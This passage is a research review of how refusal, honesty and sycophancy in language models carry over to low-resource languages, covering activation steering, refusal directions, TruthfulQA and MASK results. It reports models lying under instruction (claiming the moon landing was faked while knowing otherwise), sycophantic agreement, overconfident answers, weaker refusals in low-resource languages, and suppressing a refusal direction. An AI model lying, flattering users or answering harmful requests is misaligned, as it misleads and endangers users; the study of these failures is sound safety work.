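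The amount of text available in a language only roughly predicts how often a model will refuse harmful requests in that language. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili but 54.9% in Burmese. Llama refused 57.0% in Japanese, a high-resource language, and about 75% in Greek and Hebrew, which have less text.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the replies, and human checkers agreed with it on 92.5% of 600 replies in low-resource languages. GPT-4o-mini wrongly labelled replies as refusals more often than it missed real refusals, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower than the measured rates.

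### Failing to recognize harm, or failing to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Sinhala may not have recognized the harm, or it may have recognized it and answered anyway. The reply could look the same in both cases, but only in the second has the model's tendency to refuse carried over less well than its ability to recognize harm.

A model also has to understand the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the models with 3 to 14 billion parameters often failed to do so in lower-resource languages, whereas models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and closed commercial models identified the goal of 60.1–94.7% of requests. The three models in the study by Aziz and colleagues are in the smaller group. Such a model might detect a few alarming words in a Khmer request without understanding what the user wants, so recognizing harm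 does not prove that it could have given useful help.

### The harm signal is present but weaker

Aziz and colleagues tested whether models recognise harmful prompts by using the harmfulness direction described earlier, which runs from a model's average activations on harmless prompts to its average on harmful ones. They computed the direction from the ten high-resource languages together, then used it to score the harmfulness of prompts in all 23 languages.

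They then used AUC to measure how well the scores separated the two kinds of prompt. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In most languages the AUC was above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. In several cases a model separated the prompts well but refused few of the harmful ones.

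However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. Suppose, for example, that harmful English prompts score 7 to 9, harmless ones score 1 to 3, and the model tends to refuse anything above 5. If harmful Sinhala prompts score 3 to 5 and harmless ones score −1 to 1, the AUC is 1 in both languages, but the model refuses almost nothing in Sinhala. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't reflect this drop.

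Changing the models' activations along the direction showed that it influences refusal. Suppressing it made the models refuse much less in high-resource languages. Strengthening it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although the change had to be larger than in high-resource languages.

The AUC figures may overstate how well the models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the two kinds came from different collections. The harmful prompts came from sets written to test safety, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. A direction that separates them could partly reflect differences in style or topic.

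### Resetting the threshold

If harmful prompts in Sinhala merely score lower, a lower threshold should catch them. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language often made the direction noticeably better at classifying prompts.

They then built a fix that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier predicts from the activations whether the prompt is harmful. If it is, the system strengthens the harmfulness direction, and if not, the system suppresses it to avoid a needless refusal. The researchers trained the classifier on prompts in high-resource languages, then chose the threshold using those prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.

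The table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods that also adjust activations, adapted here to use the same data.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
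| AdaSteer, 32 examples of each kind | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST, 32 examples of each kind | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| New classifier, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New classifier, 32 examples of each kind | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The new method closed just over half of the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages in refusals of harmful requests. This is a fairer measure of its effect than its 21-point lead over CAST, because CAST did no better than leaving the models alone. No model's average score on the Global MMLU knowledge test fell.

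The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. With high-resource data alone, the repair lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0, and adding the target-language examples raised it to 41.5. They mattered much less for Gemma, where a classifier tuned on one low-resource language worked about as well on the others.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In 93.7% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had judged a harmful prompt to be harmless. In 67.8% of Qwen's, the classifier had correctly flagged the prompt and the system had strengthened the direction, but the model still did not refuse. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts for Qwen, and 52.1% of all harmful prompts were flagged but still not refused, which moving the threshold can't fix.

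The repair worked with a few dozen examples. That could hardly have been enough to teach the models to refuse from scratch, so much of the missing refusal behaviour must already have been available in these languages. The repair's success is better evidence of this than the AUC figures, which show only that the information is present.

### Four African languages with little of the English signal

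Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a bleaker conclusion. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with seven to eight billion parameters, and asked how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts also appears in each language. Let r be the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Their measure is

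retained component = 100 × ( r(English) · r(target) ) / ( r(English) · r(English) ).

A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in the target language are as far from harmless ones along the English direction as they are in English. Zero means no separation, and a negative value means that the harmful prompts appear less harmful than the harmless ones.

Each harmful prompt came in two versions. The first was a translation from English that native speakers corrected. For the second, native speakers rewrote the translation with local idioms and settings but kept the harmful intent. The table gives the retained component at layer 16 of each model, first for the translated version and then for the localized one.

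| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal.

Localizing the prompts lowered the figure in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about three points. The loss was nearly as large with plain translations, so local phrasing can't explain most of it.

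Aziz and colleagues also tested local content with IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. It includes harms specific to Indonesia, such as those involving regional separatism or religious tensions. The unmodified models refused only 6.0–16.2% of these prompts, and the repair raised this to 60.4–88.7%. The classifier missed 2.4–3.3% of the prompts about region-specific sensitivities, but a classifier that flags almost everything would also miss few harmful prompts. In a related test that also counted false alarms, the best classifiers averaged about 90% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma but only 71% for Llama.

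### Do the two studies conflict?

Aziz and colleagues found that models separate harmful from harmless prompts well in low-resource languages, while Oppong and colleagues found that hardly any of the English signal survives. Both studies covered Swahili and Amharic in Llama and Qwen2.5. Their results agree at least for Llama, which retained far more of the English signal in Swahili than in Amharic and refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic.

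Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. The retained component can also be written as

retained component = 100 × cos θ × ‖r(target)‖ / ‖r(English)‖,

where θ is the angle between the two differences. In Swahili, Llama's difference had a cosine of 0.46 with the English one and was 59% as long, which gives 27%. AUC, by contrast, depends on how large the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is compared with the spread of scores within each group. Suppose the English gap is five times the spread and the scores follow a normal distribution. If the target language retains 30% of the gap and the spread stays the same, the AUC is still 0.86. If it retains 10%, the AUC drops to 0.64. A retained component of 27% is therefore compatible with good separation.

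Half of the figures for translated prompts are negative, which is much harder to reconcile with the AUC. A negative figure means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, and the AUC would then normally be below 0.5. The two teams must have been measuring somewhat different things.

Unlike Oppong and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, which tends to average out features peculiar to English. For each model, they also chose the layer where the direction affected refusal most. Their harmful prompts were mostly direct instructions, while Oppong and colleagues used questions from the Do-Not-Answer dataset, which may be less obviously harmful.

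The African study also includes no language besides English in which the models usually refuse, such as German, so we don't know how much of the English signal a language needs for refusal to work. Llama refuses most harmful requests in German, although Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable comparison language exists for models of this size. They do acknowledge that the models split Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the activations before any judgment about harm.

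A model may still be able to refuse in a language whose prompts carry only a weak English signal. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports restoring refusals in Hausa, Igbo, Igala and Yoruba by adjusting activations with a direction computed only from English. Hausa is one of the languages in which Oppong and colleagues found almost no English signal. Most likely, the models can refuse in Hausa, but harmful Hausa prompts seldom trigger the refusal. Under some conditions, the method had the opposite of the intended effect.

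Both explanations of the refusal gap may be right, but for different languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three models on translations of 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages. They paired each prompt with a harmless one of the same length and structure, so that style would not easily reveal which one was harmful. They trained a separate classifier on the activations for each language rather than relying on the English direction.

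These classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in languages with at least as much text as Swahili, but in Yoruba and Zulu they performed close to chance on the models' later layers. Qwen2.5 still failed to refuse 96% of the harmful Swahili prompts, and Llama failed to refuse 100% of the Yoruba ones and 97% of the Zulu ones. The models seem to have detected the harm in Swahili without acting on it, whereas in Yoruba and Zulu they seem to have failed to detect it. Only the Swahili pattern is evidence for Soares's claim that ability generalizes further than good conduct.

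The Yoruba result still has to be reconciled with the high AUC that Aziz and colleagues found for that language. Their unmatched prompts may have made the task easier, and they read the activations at earlier layers. Poor translations could also affect matched pairs more, because if two prompts differ only in one phrase and the translation garbles that phrase, the meaningful difference between them is lost.

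### Do all languages share one refusal direction?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English. They found that refusal directions computed separately in different languages were roughly parallel. Changing activations along the English direction changed refusal in all 14 languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai also changed refusal in the other languages. The models therefore appear to use much the same internal feature for refusal in all the languages where they refuse reliably.

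Yoruba was the only low-resource language in the study by the stricter standards. Strengthening the English refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B cut the share of harmful requests the model answered to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The method may also overstate how similar the refusal directions are across languages, because Wang and colleagues computed each one only from harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse.

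They attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares how close each prompt lies to its own group and to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are distinct, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22. But weak separation can't be the whole explanation, because Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though Llama answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

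The choice of judge affects these figures considerably. Wang and colleagues had another model judge English translations of the replies, and found that Llama answered 29.2% of harmful Korean requests. Aziz and colleagues tested the same Llama model on the same test set, and found that it failed to refuse 49.5%.

In October 2026, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

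| Language | Harmful requests answered | After strengthening the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not reported | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The direction computed from English prompts worked almost completely in Belarusian and about halfway in Bashkir and Tajik, so languages share it to different degrees. The three languages differed more sharply when the direction was computed from their own prompts. The Belarusian direction affected refusal in most of the tested languages, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect in any of them, including Bashkir and Tajik.

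Part of the reason may be that the signal is at a different layer of the network. At layer 30, where the English and Belarusian directions came from, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar at about layers 20 to 25. Oppong and colleagues compared languages at a single layer in their main table, so they could have missed a signal at another layer.

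This replication covered one model and did not test how well that model understands Bashkir or Tajik. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not of the three languages in the study.

### From recognition to refusal

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) tried to find where the refusal process breaks down in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major languages of India. They used 100 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

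In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions were nearly the same in every language, with a cosine of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. But the signal was weaker outside English, where the difference vector between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 22–25, compared with 37.4 in English.

The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Recognising harm and refusing were therefore separate steps, which helps explain how one can carry over to another language without the other. The two steps were still connected. Strengthening the harmfulness direction while the model wrote its reply made it refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same strength made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts.

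The later steps also seem to depend more on the language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most associated with harmful prompts in each language and layer. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared experts divided by the number that appeared on either list. Between English and the Indian languages, the overlap averaged 0.43 in the middle of the network and 0.03 at the last layer, about the level expected by chance. The model may therefore use a shared process to recognise harm in English and Hindi, but mostly different parts of the network to turn that recognition into a refusal.

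Sarvam-30B's visible reasoning was mostly in English script even when the prompt was in an Indian language, but this did not remove the gap. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same loss of overlap. It answered 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The evidence that recognition and refusal are separate comes only from Sarvam-30B, and the interventions used fairly small sets of prompts.

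### Shared neurons and pathways

Other researchers have looked for individual parts of a model that support refusal in several languages. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, identified neurons that matter for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones, and then picked out those that English shares with each other language. The shared neurons made up less than 0.3% of the model. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested 16 models on MultiJail.)

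To test whether these neurons help cause refusals, the researchers disabled them and measured the harmful-answer rate in languages other than English. On AdvBench-x, the rate rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3 8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed it by less than half a percentage point. The shared neurons therefore contribute to refusal, but the modest rise in Llama suggests that much of its refusal depends on other parts of the model.

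*Who Bridges Safety?* extends the idea to pathways, which are links between safety-related neurons in neighbouring layers. Disabling the pathways that English shares with other languages raised the harmful-answer rate in those languages from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3 8B, and from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling random pathways again had almost no effect. Oddly, disabling all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen3, including the shared ones, raised the rate only to 82.7%. If each pathway simply added some safety, disabling more of them should have raised the rate further.

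In both studies, models were safer in languages that shared more of these parts with English. The overlap may not be the cause, because a language with more training text probably shares more of the model's internals with English overall, and the model is also more likely to have had safety training in that language.

A training experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues updated only the English safety neurons (those that matter for refusal in English), using the same safety examples in several languages, and then tested a language they had left out. When they left out Bengali, Llama's harmful-answer rate in Bengali fell from 66–73% to 13–15% on two tests. Changing these neurons can therefore improve refusal in a language that the new training did not include.

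Training on English examples alone was much less reliable. It reduced Llama's average rate on AdvBench-x from 30.2% to 7.2% but raised Gemma 2 9B's from 7.8% to 42.9%. Most of Llama's improvement with multilingual examples came from the examples rather than the choice of neurons. Training an equal number of random neurons on the same examples cut its rate to 5.2%, compared with 0.2% for the safety neurons.

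## Honesty across languages

A model can refuse a dangerous request with little knowledge of the subject, but to answer a question truthfully, it needs both the right fact and a tendency to state it accurately. A false answer in Basque could therefore come from weaker honesty or weaker knowledge, and some tests of honesty separate the two much better than others.

### Truth, ignorance and lies

"Honesty" can mean giving true answers, admitting ignorance or not lying.

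Giving true answers depends partly on knowledge. TruthfulQA, a widely used English test of common misconceptions, includes a question about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US. The correct answer is "nothing". A model that answers "burn it" may simply lack knowledge of American law.

Admitting ignorance is closer to a pure alignment behaviour. For example, a model might reply "I don't know" when asked what year an obscure club was founded, even though a guess would sound more helpful. Developers can train for this, but the model also needs some ability to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

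The most direct measure of a model's alignment is whether it lies, meaning that it asserts something it represents as false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports tests of the model's abilities and safety, including a clear case of lying. In a test called MASK, a user or a developer's instructions push the model to contradict its stated belief. Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it recognized that the claim was false, but it followed the instructions because it judged the request to be fairly harmless.

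A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results on both MASK and AA-Omniscience, an English test of factual knowledge that models take without web search. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the factual questions correctly, the lowest share among the Claude models compared, but it had the lowest lying rate on MASK, at 3.1%. Mythos 5 answered about 73% correctly and lied in 8.6% of cases on MASK.

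### Equally honest, but wrong more often

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions in some language, and admits ignorance on a share a of the rest. If it always states what it knows and its guesses are always wrong, then

false answers = (1 − K)(1 − a).

Anthropic's main measure of factual honesty is the net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. In this simple case it equals

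net score = K − (1 − K)(1 − a).

The table applies these formulas to an invented model that knows twice as many of the answers in English as in Basque.

| Invented example | English | Basque, equally honest | Basque, more honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer (K) | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Admits ignorance when it doesn't know (a) | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Withheld answers | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| False answers | 10% | 30% | 15% |
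| Net score | 70 | 10 | 25 |

In the middle column, the model admits ignorance on the same share of the questions it can't answer in Basque as in English, but it gives three times as many false answers in Basque. In the last column, it admits ignorance on a larger share in Basque but still gives more false answers than in English. It would have to admit ignorance on 83% of the Basque questions it can't answer to bring its false answers down to the English level.

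Basque speakers are worse off in both cases, so the rate of false answers matters to them whatever its cause. But to find out whether honesty carried over, we need to know how often the model withheld an answer as well as how often it was wrong. An estimate of a is the number of withheld answers divided by the number of withheld and wrong answers together. (Lucky guesses make this slightly too high.)

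The AA-Omniscience results for Claude models show how much difference this can make, although they compare models rather than languages. Some of the figures below are derived from others that Anthropic reports.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Withheld, as a share of all answers that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 50% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 58% | 21.2% | about 21% | about 49% |
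| Mythos 5 | 73.4% | 20.9% | 5.7% | 21% |

Mythos 5 has by far the best net score and the fewest wrong answers because it knew more, but when it lacked the right answer, it was much less likely than the others to admit it didn't know. If these results came from one model in three languages, the model would look most honest by net score in the language where it was most inclined to guess.

### TruthfulQA in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish

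*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of truthfulness across languages. Professional translators put all 817 TruthfulQA questions into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, keeping their American setting so that every language had the same test. Spanish, Catalan and Galician are closely related, while Basque has no known relatives and the least training text of the five languages, including English.

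The researchers tested six open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each one before post-training (the base model) and after it (the tuned model), for a total of 12 models.

They scored the answers in three ways. Human evaluators checked 100 answers per language from each of four models. A judge model, which the researchers trained on English examples and machine translations of them, scored all the answers. They also used the standard multiple-choice score, which looks only at the probabilities a model assigns to a list of ready-made answers:

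score = P(true answers) / [ P(true answers) + P(false answers) ].

The multiple-choice score was nearly the same in English and the three Romance languages. For tuned models, it averaged 57.1–58.2% in those four languages and 51.7% in Basque. It also agreed with the human evaluators much less than the judge did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the humans was 0.70–0.75 in those four languages and 0.60 in Basque.

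| | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, truthful (judge) | 46.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 42.1% |
| Tuned models, truthful (judge) | 76.5% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 67.1% | 55.1% |
| Three tuned models, truthful (humans) | 69% | 68% | 65% | 60% | 48% |
| Base models, uninformative replies (judge) | 6.0% | 18.7% | 14.9% | 18.4% | 6.5% |

Tuned models were most truthful in English and least truthful in Basque. Calvo Figueras and colleagues report smaller differences between languages than they had expected. This is fair for the Romance languages, where tuned models retained 88–94% of their English score. In Basque, however, they retained 72%, and the share of untruthful answers almost doubled, from 23.5% to 44.9%. Averaging base and tuned models makes the gaps look smaller, because the base models' scores in the Romance languages are too high.

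Base models' truthfulness scores in Spanish and Galician are too high because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. The models gave such uninformative replies about three times as often in these languages as in English. Their higher scores in Spanish and Galician are therefore weak evidence that they made true statements more often than in English.

The score also doesn't measure the quality of a truthful answer. Gemma 2 27B, the best model overall, gave longer answers in English, with more explanation of why a misconception was wrong, so a Basque speaker may get a correct answer without the explanation that would make it convincing.

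Translation errors probably didn't cause the gap. When the researchers replaced the professional translations with machine translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tuned models' average scores changed by one point or less in every language. About 100 individual verdicts still differed between the two versions, often because a synonym in the question changed whether a model repeated the misconception.

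### What post-training carried over

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong, so a base model, which imitates human text, will often repeat the error. When asked in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, all the base models answered that you get two earthworms. Post-training raised the average English score by 30 points. It may have taught the models some facts, but much of the gain probably came from reducing their tendency to repeat popular errors, which is a change in alignment behaviour.

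The average gain was 20.5 points in Spanish (a transfer ratio of 0.68), 19.1 in Catalan (0.63) and 13.0 in both Galician and Basque (0.43). The ratios for the Romance languages are too low because the "no comment" replies inflated the base models' scores. If we assume the judge marked every uninformative reply as truthful, and subtract those replies from the base models' scores, the ratios become 1.08 for Spanish, 0.94 for Catalan, 0.87 for Galician and 0.54 for Basque.

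This correction is rough. Tuned models also gave some uninformative replies, and the human evaluators found slightly more of them in Galician and Basque, so those two ratios are probably still somewhat too high. Even so, most of the gain seems to have carried over to the Romance languages, and much less of it to Basque.

The Basque average hides a large difference between model families. Base models were about as informative in Basque as in English, so the plain scores are easier to compare.

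| Model | Gain in English | Gain in Basque | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 28.3 | 31.9 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.9 | 27.7 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 10.3 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.7 | 3.5 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.1 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1 | 2.0 | 0.07 |

In the two Gemma models, most or all of the gain also appeared in Basque. In three of the four Llama models, almost none of it did. With 817 questions, a gain of two or three points could be chance. Human evaluators saw the same pattern in Llama 3 70B, whose share of truthful answers rose from 36% to 67% in English after post-training but went from 54% to 48% in Basque.

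Poor Basque could explain the result for some models, since the researchers noticed that several base models had trouble understanding Basque questions, but it doesn't fit the larger Llama models well. Before post-training, both 70B models were about as truthful in Basque as in English, so they could apparently understand many of the questions. Either the new resistance to misconceptions did not extend to Basque, or post-training weakened the models' Basque and cancelled out the benefit. The first would support Soares's view that good conduct generalizes less far than ability, while the second would be a loss of ability.

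Some of Gemma's apparent transfer from English may have been direct training, since Google may have used more languages in post-training than Meta did. The comparison still shows that truthfulness can carry over almost completely to a language with little training text, but that it doesn't always do so, even in a model that gained just as much in English.

Of the 817 questions, 288 concern universal knowledge, such as why chameleons change colour, and 529 depend on a time or place, as the flag question does. Tuned models did much better on the universal questions in every language, with some scores close to 90%. Scores on a test with only universal questions would depend less on what a model knows about America, but they would leave little room to tell strong models apart.

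### Do models admit ignorance where they know less?

If a model's tendency to decline questions it can't answer carried over to other languages, it would decline more often in the languages where it could answer fewer questions. The base models in the TruthfulQA study did not follow this pattern. They were least truthful in Basque, but only 6.5% of their replies in that language were uninformative, compared with 18.7% in Spanish. The prompt included an example question about the square root of a banana, with "I have no comment" as its answer. The models may have copied that phrase more readily in some languages than in others, whether or not they could answer the question.

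Post-training did not clearly fix this. Human evaluators judged 27% of Gemma 2 27B's English answers untruthful and 10% uninformative. In Basque, 38% were untruthful and the uninformative share was still 10%. Llama 3 8B's untruthful answers rose from 33% in English to 66% in Basque, and its uninformative ones from 2% to 12%. Llama therefore avoided answering a little more often in Basque, but not nearly enough to offset its extra errors.

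These figures come from 100 questions per language, and an uninformative reply may be vague or off-topic rather than an admission of ignorance. TruthfulQA is also poorly suited to finding such admissions, because a model that has learned a misconception may have no internal sign that the belief is false.

Questions about obscure facts are a better test. Anthropic uses ECLeKTic, which tests facts that only one language's Wikipedia covered. Its 12 languages are English, German, French, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish, none as thinly covered online as Swahili or Yoruba. The model answers without web search, and each answer counts as correct, wrong or withheld.

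Anthropic made the test harder during 2026. In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 used each question only in the language of its original article, where the model was most likely to have read the answer. In April, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on the full set, including the translated questions. Models often fail to recall in one language facts they learned in another, so a lower score on the later version would not mean that a model had become less honest.

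Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) again shows that a model's knowledge and its tendency to withhold uncertain answers can improve separately. Mythos 5 answered a larger share of the ECLeKTic questions correctly than any earlier Claude model, and its net score was well above those of Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and roughly level with that of Mythos Preview. Across ECLeKTic and three English tests, Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's progress to greater knowledge, and Opus 4.8's mainly to withholding answers when uncertain. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of wrong answers on three of the four tests.

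Reasoning longer does not necessarily help either. In the February test, Opus 4.6 got its highest share of correct answers when set to reason longer, but its net score fell slightly, so its wrong answers must have increased by more than its correct ones.

Anthropic treats ECLeKTic as a single measure across its 12 languages, so these comparisons show which models are more reliable overall, but not whether Claude admits ignorance as readily in Hindi as in English. The test is well suited to answering that, because the same questions appear in every language. One would calculate, for each language, how often the model withheld an answer when it didn't give a correct one, and check whether that rate stays the same in languages where the model knows less. Two of Anthropic's later cards, for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, report factual accuracy only on the English AA-Omniscience test.

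### Confidence and accuracy

Withholding an answer is an all-or-nothing choice, but a model can also say how sure it is. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × | accuracy_g − confidence_g |,

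where n_g is the number of answers in a group and N is the total.

Calibration allows a fairer comparison between languages than accuracy does, because a model can be perfectly calibrated in a language in which its accuracy is low. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Basque. If it states 90% confidence in both languages, its calibration error is zero in English and 30 percentage points in Basque. If it instead states 60% confidence in Basque, its calibration has carried over completely despite its lower accuracy.

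Models seem to have some of the information this would require. Piratla and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same question varied, and a model could treat that variation as a reason to sound less sure or to withhold the answer.

Greater ability does not guarantee that honesty will carry over to other languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but made up factual claims slightly more often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. These findings are not broken down by language, but a habit of overstating confidence that causes few errors in English would cause many more in languages where models are unsure more often.

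### Lying in another language

To show that a model lied, a tester has to know what it represents as true, which is harder to establish across languages. A model that gives the right date in Hindi and a wrong one in Korean has contradicted itself, but it may have been unable to recall the date in Korean. To test for lying in Korean, the tester has to establish the model's belief with a neutral question in Korean, then apply pressure to lie in Korean too.

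One of Anthropic's other tests has a structure that would suit this. It asks about invented concepts and non-existent research in two ways. The direct question is whether the thing exists, and the indirect one takes its existence for granted, for example by asking how people usually apply it. If a model denies that the thing exists when asked directly but then explains how to apply it, it is asserting something it has just rejected. (It may do so to please the user, which overlaps with sycophancy.)

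Anthropic made the test harder because both Opus models it tested scored above 96% on the February version. The score is the share of false premises that the model rejects both times. It still partly depends on knowledge, because a model that mistakes an invented theory for a real one also loses points. In a translated version, this would happen more often in languages the model knows less well. Counting only the premises that the model rejects when asked directly in the same language would remove most of the problem.

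MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it believes, so ignorance alone should not raise the lying rate. Anthropic reports one MASK rate per model, from 904 prompts, with no breakdown by language. The low lying rates of recent Claude models, such as Sonnet 5's 3.1%, are therefore not evidence that these models would lie as rarely in Basque. TruthfulQA can't supply that evidence either, because it checks answers against the facts without establishing what the model believes. Anthropic says in its September card that its automated audit of Claude's behaviour gives too little weight to some problems, including those that arise more readily in other languages.

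## Sycophancy across languages

If a model calls a false claim true because the user believes the claim, it is being both dishonest and sycophantic. Sycophancy can also occur when there is no right answer, as when a model endorses whatever opinion the user holds. Ignorance complicates tests of sycophancy, as it does tests of honesty, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little reason to stand by the one it gave.

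### How testers apply pressure

In a challenge test, the model answers a question, the user objects, and the model answers again. The score is the share of answers that change. In an opinion test, the question includes someone's view, and the score is the share of replies that agree with it. A program can compare multiple-choice answers, but free replies usually need a judge model to label them as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. Some researchers instead write an agreeing and a disagreeing reply and check which one the model assigns the higher probability.

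How sycophantic a model appears can depend heavily on the kind of pressure applied. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 commercial models on short moral dilemmas. They ranked the models by how far a contrary opinion moved them, and again by how far a bare objection did. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.01. Compared with simply asking again, a contrary opinion made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often, and a mild objection 4.0 points more often. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Two studies that apply different kinds of pressure can therefore find different levels of sycophancy in the same language without either being wrong.

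### More agreement where there is less text

The broadest study comes from Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, using 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities. In one prompt, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. One ready-made reply agrees, and the other points out that tax evasion is illegal. The model's score for a reply of N tokens is

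score = (1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens).

Dividing by N keeps a reply from scoring lower just because it is longer. A model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply scores higher.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
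| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

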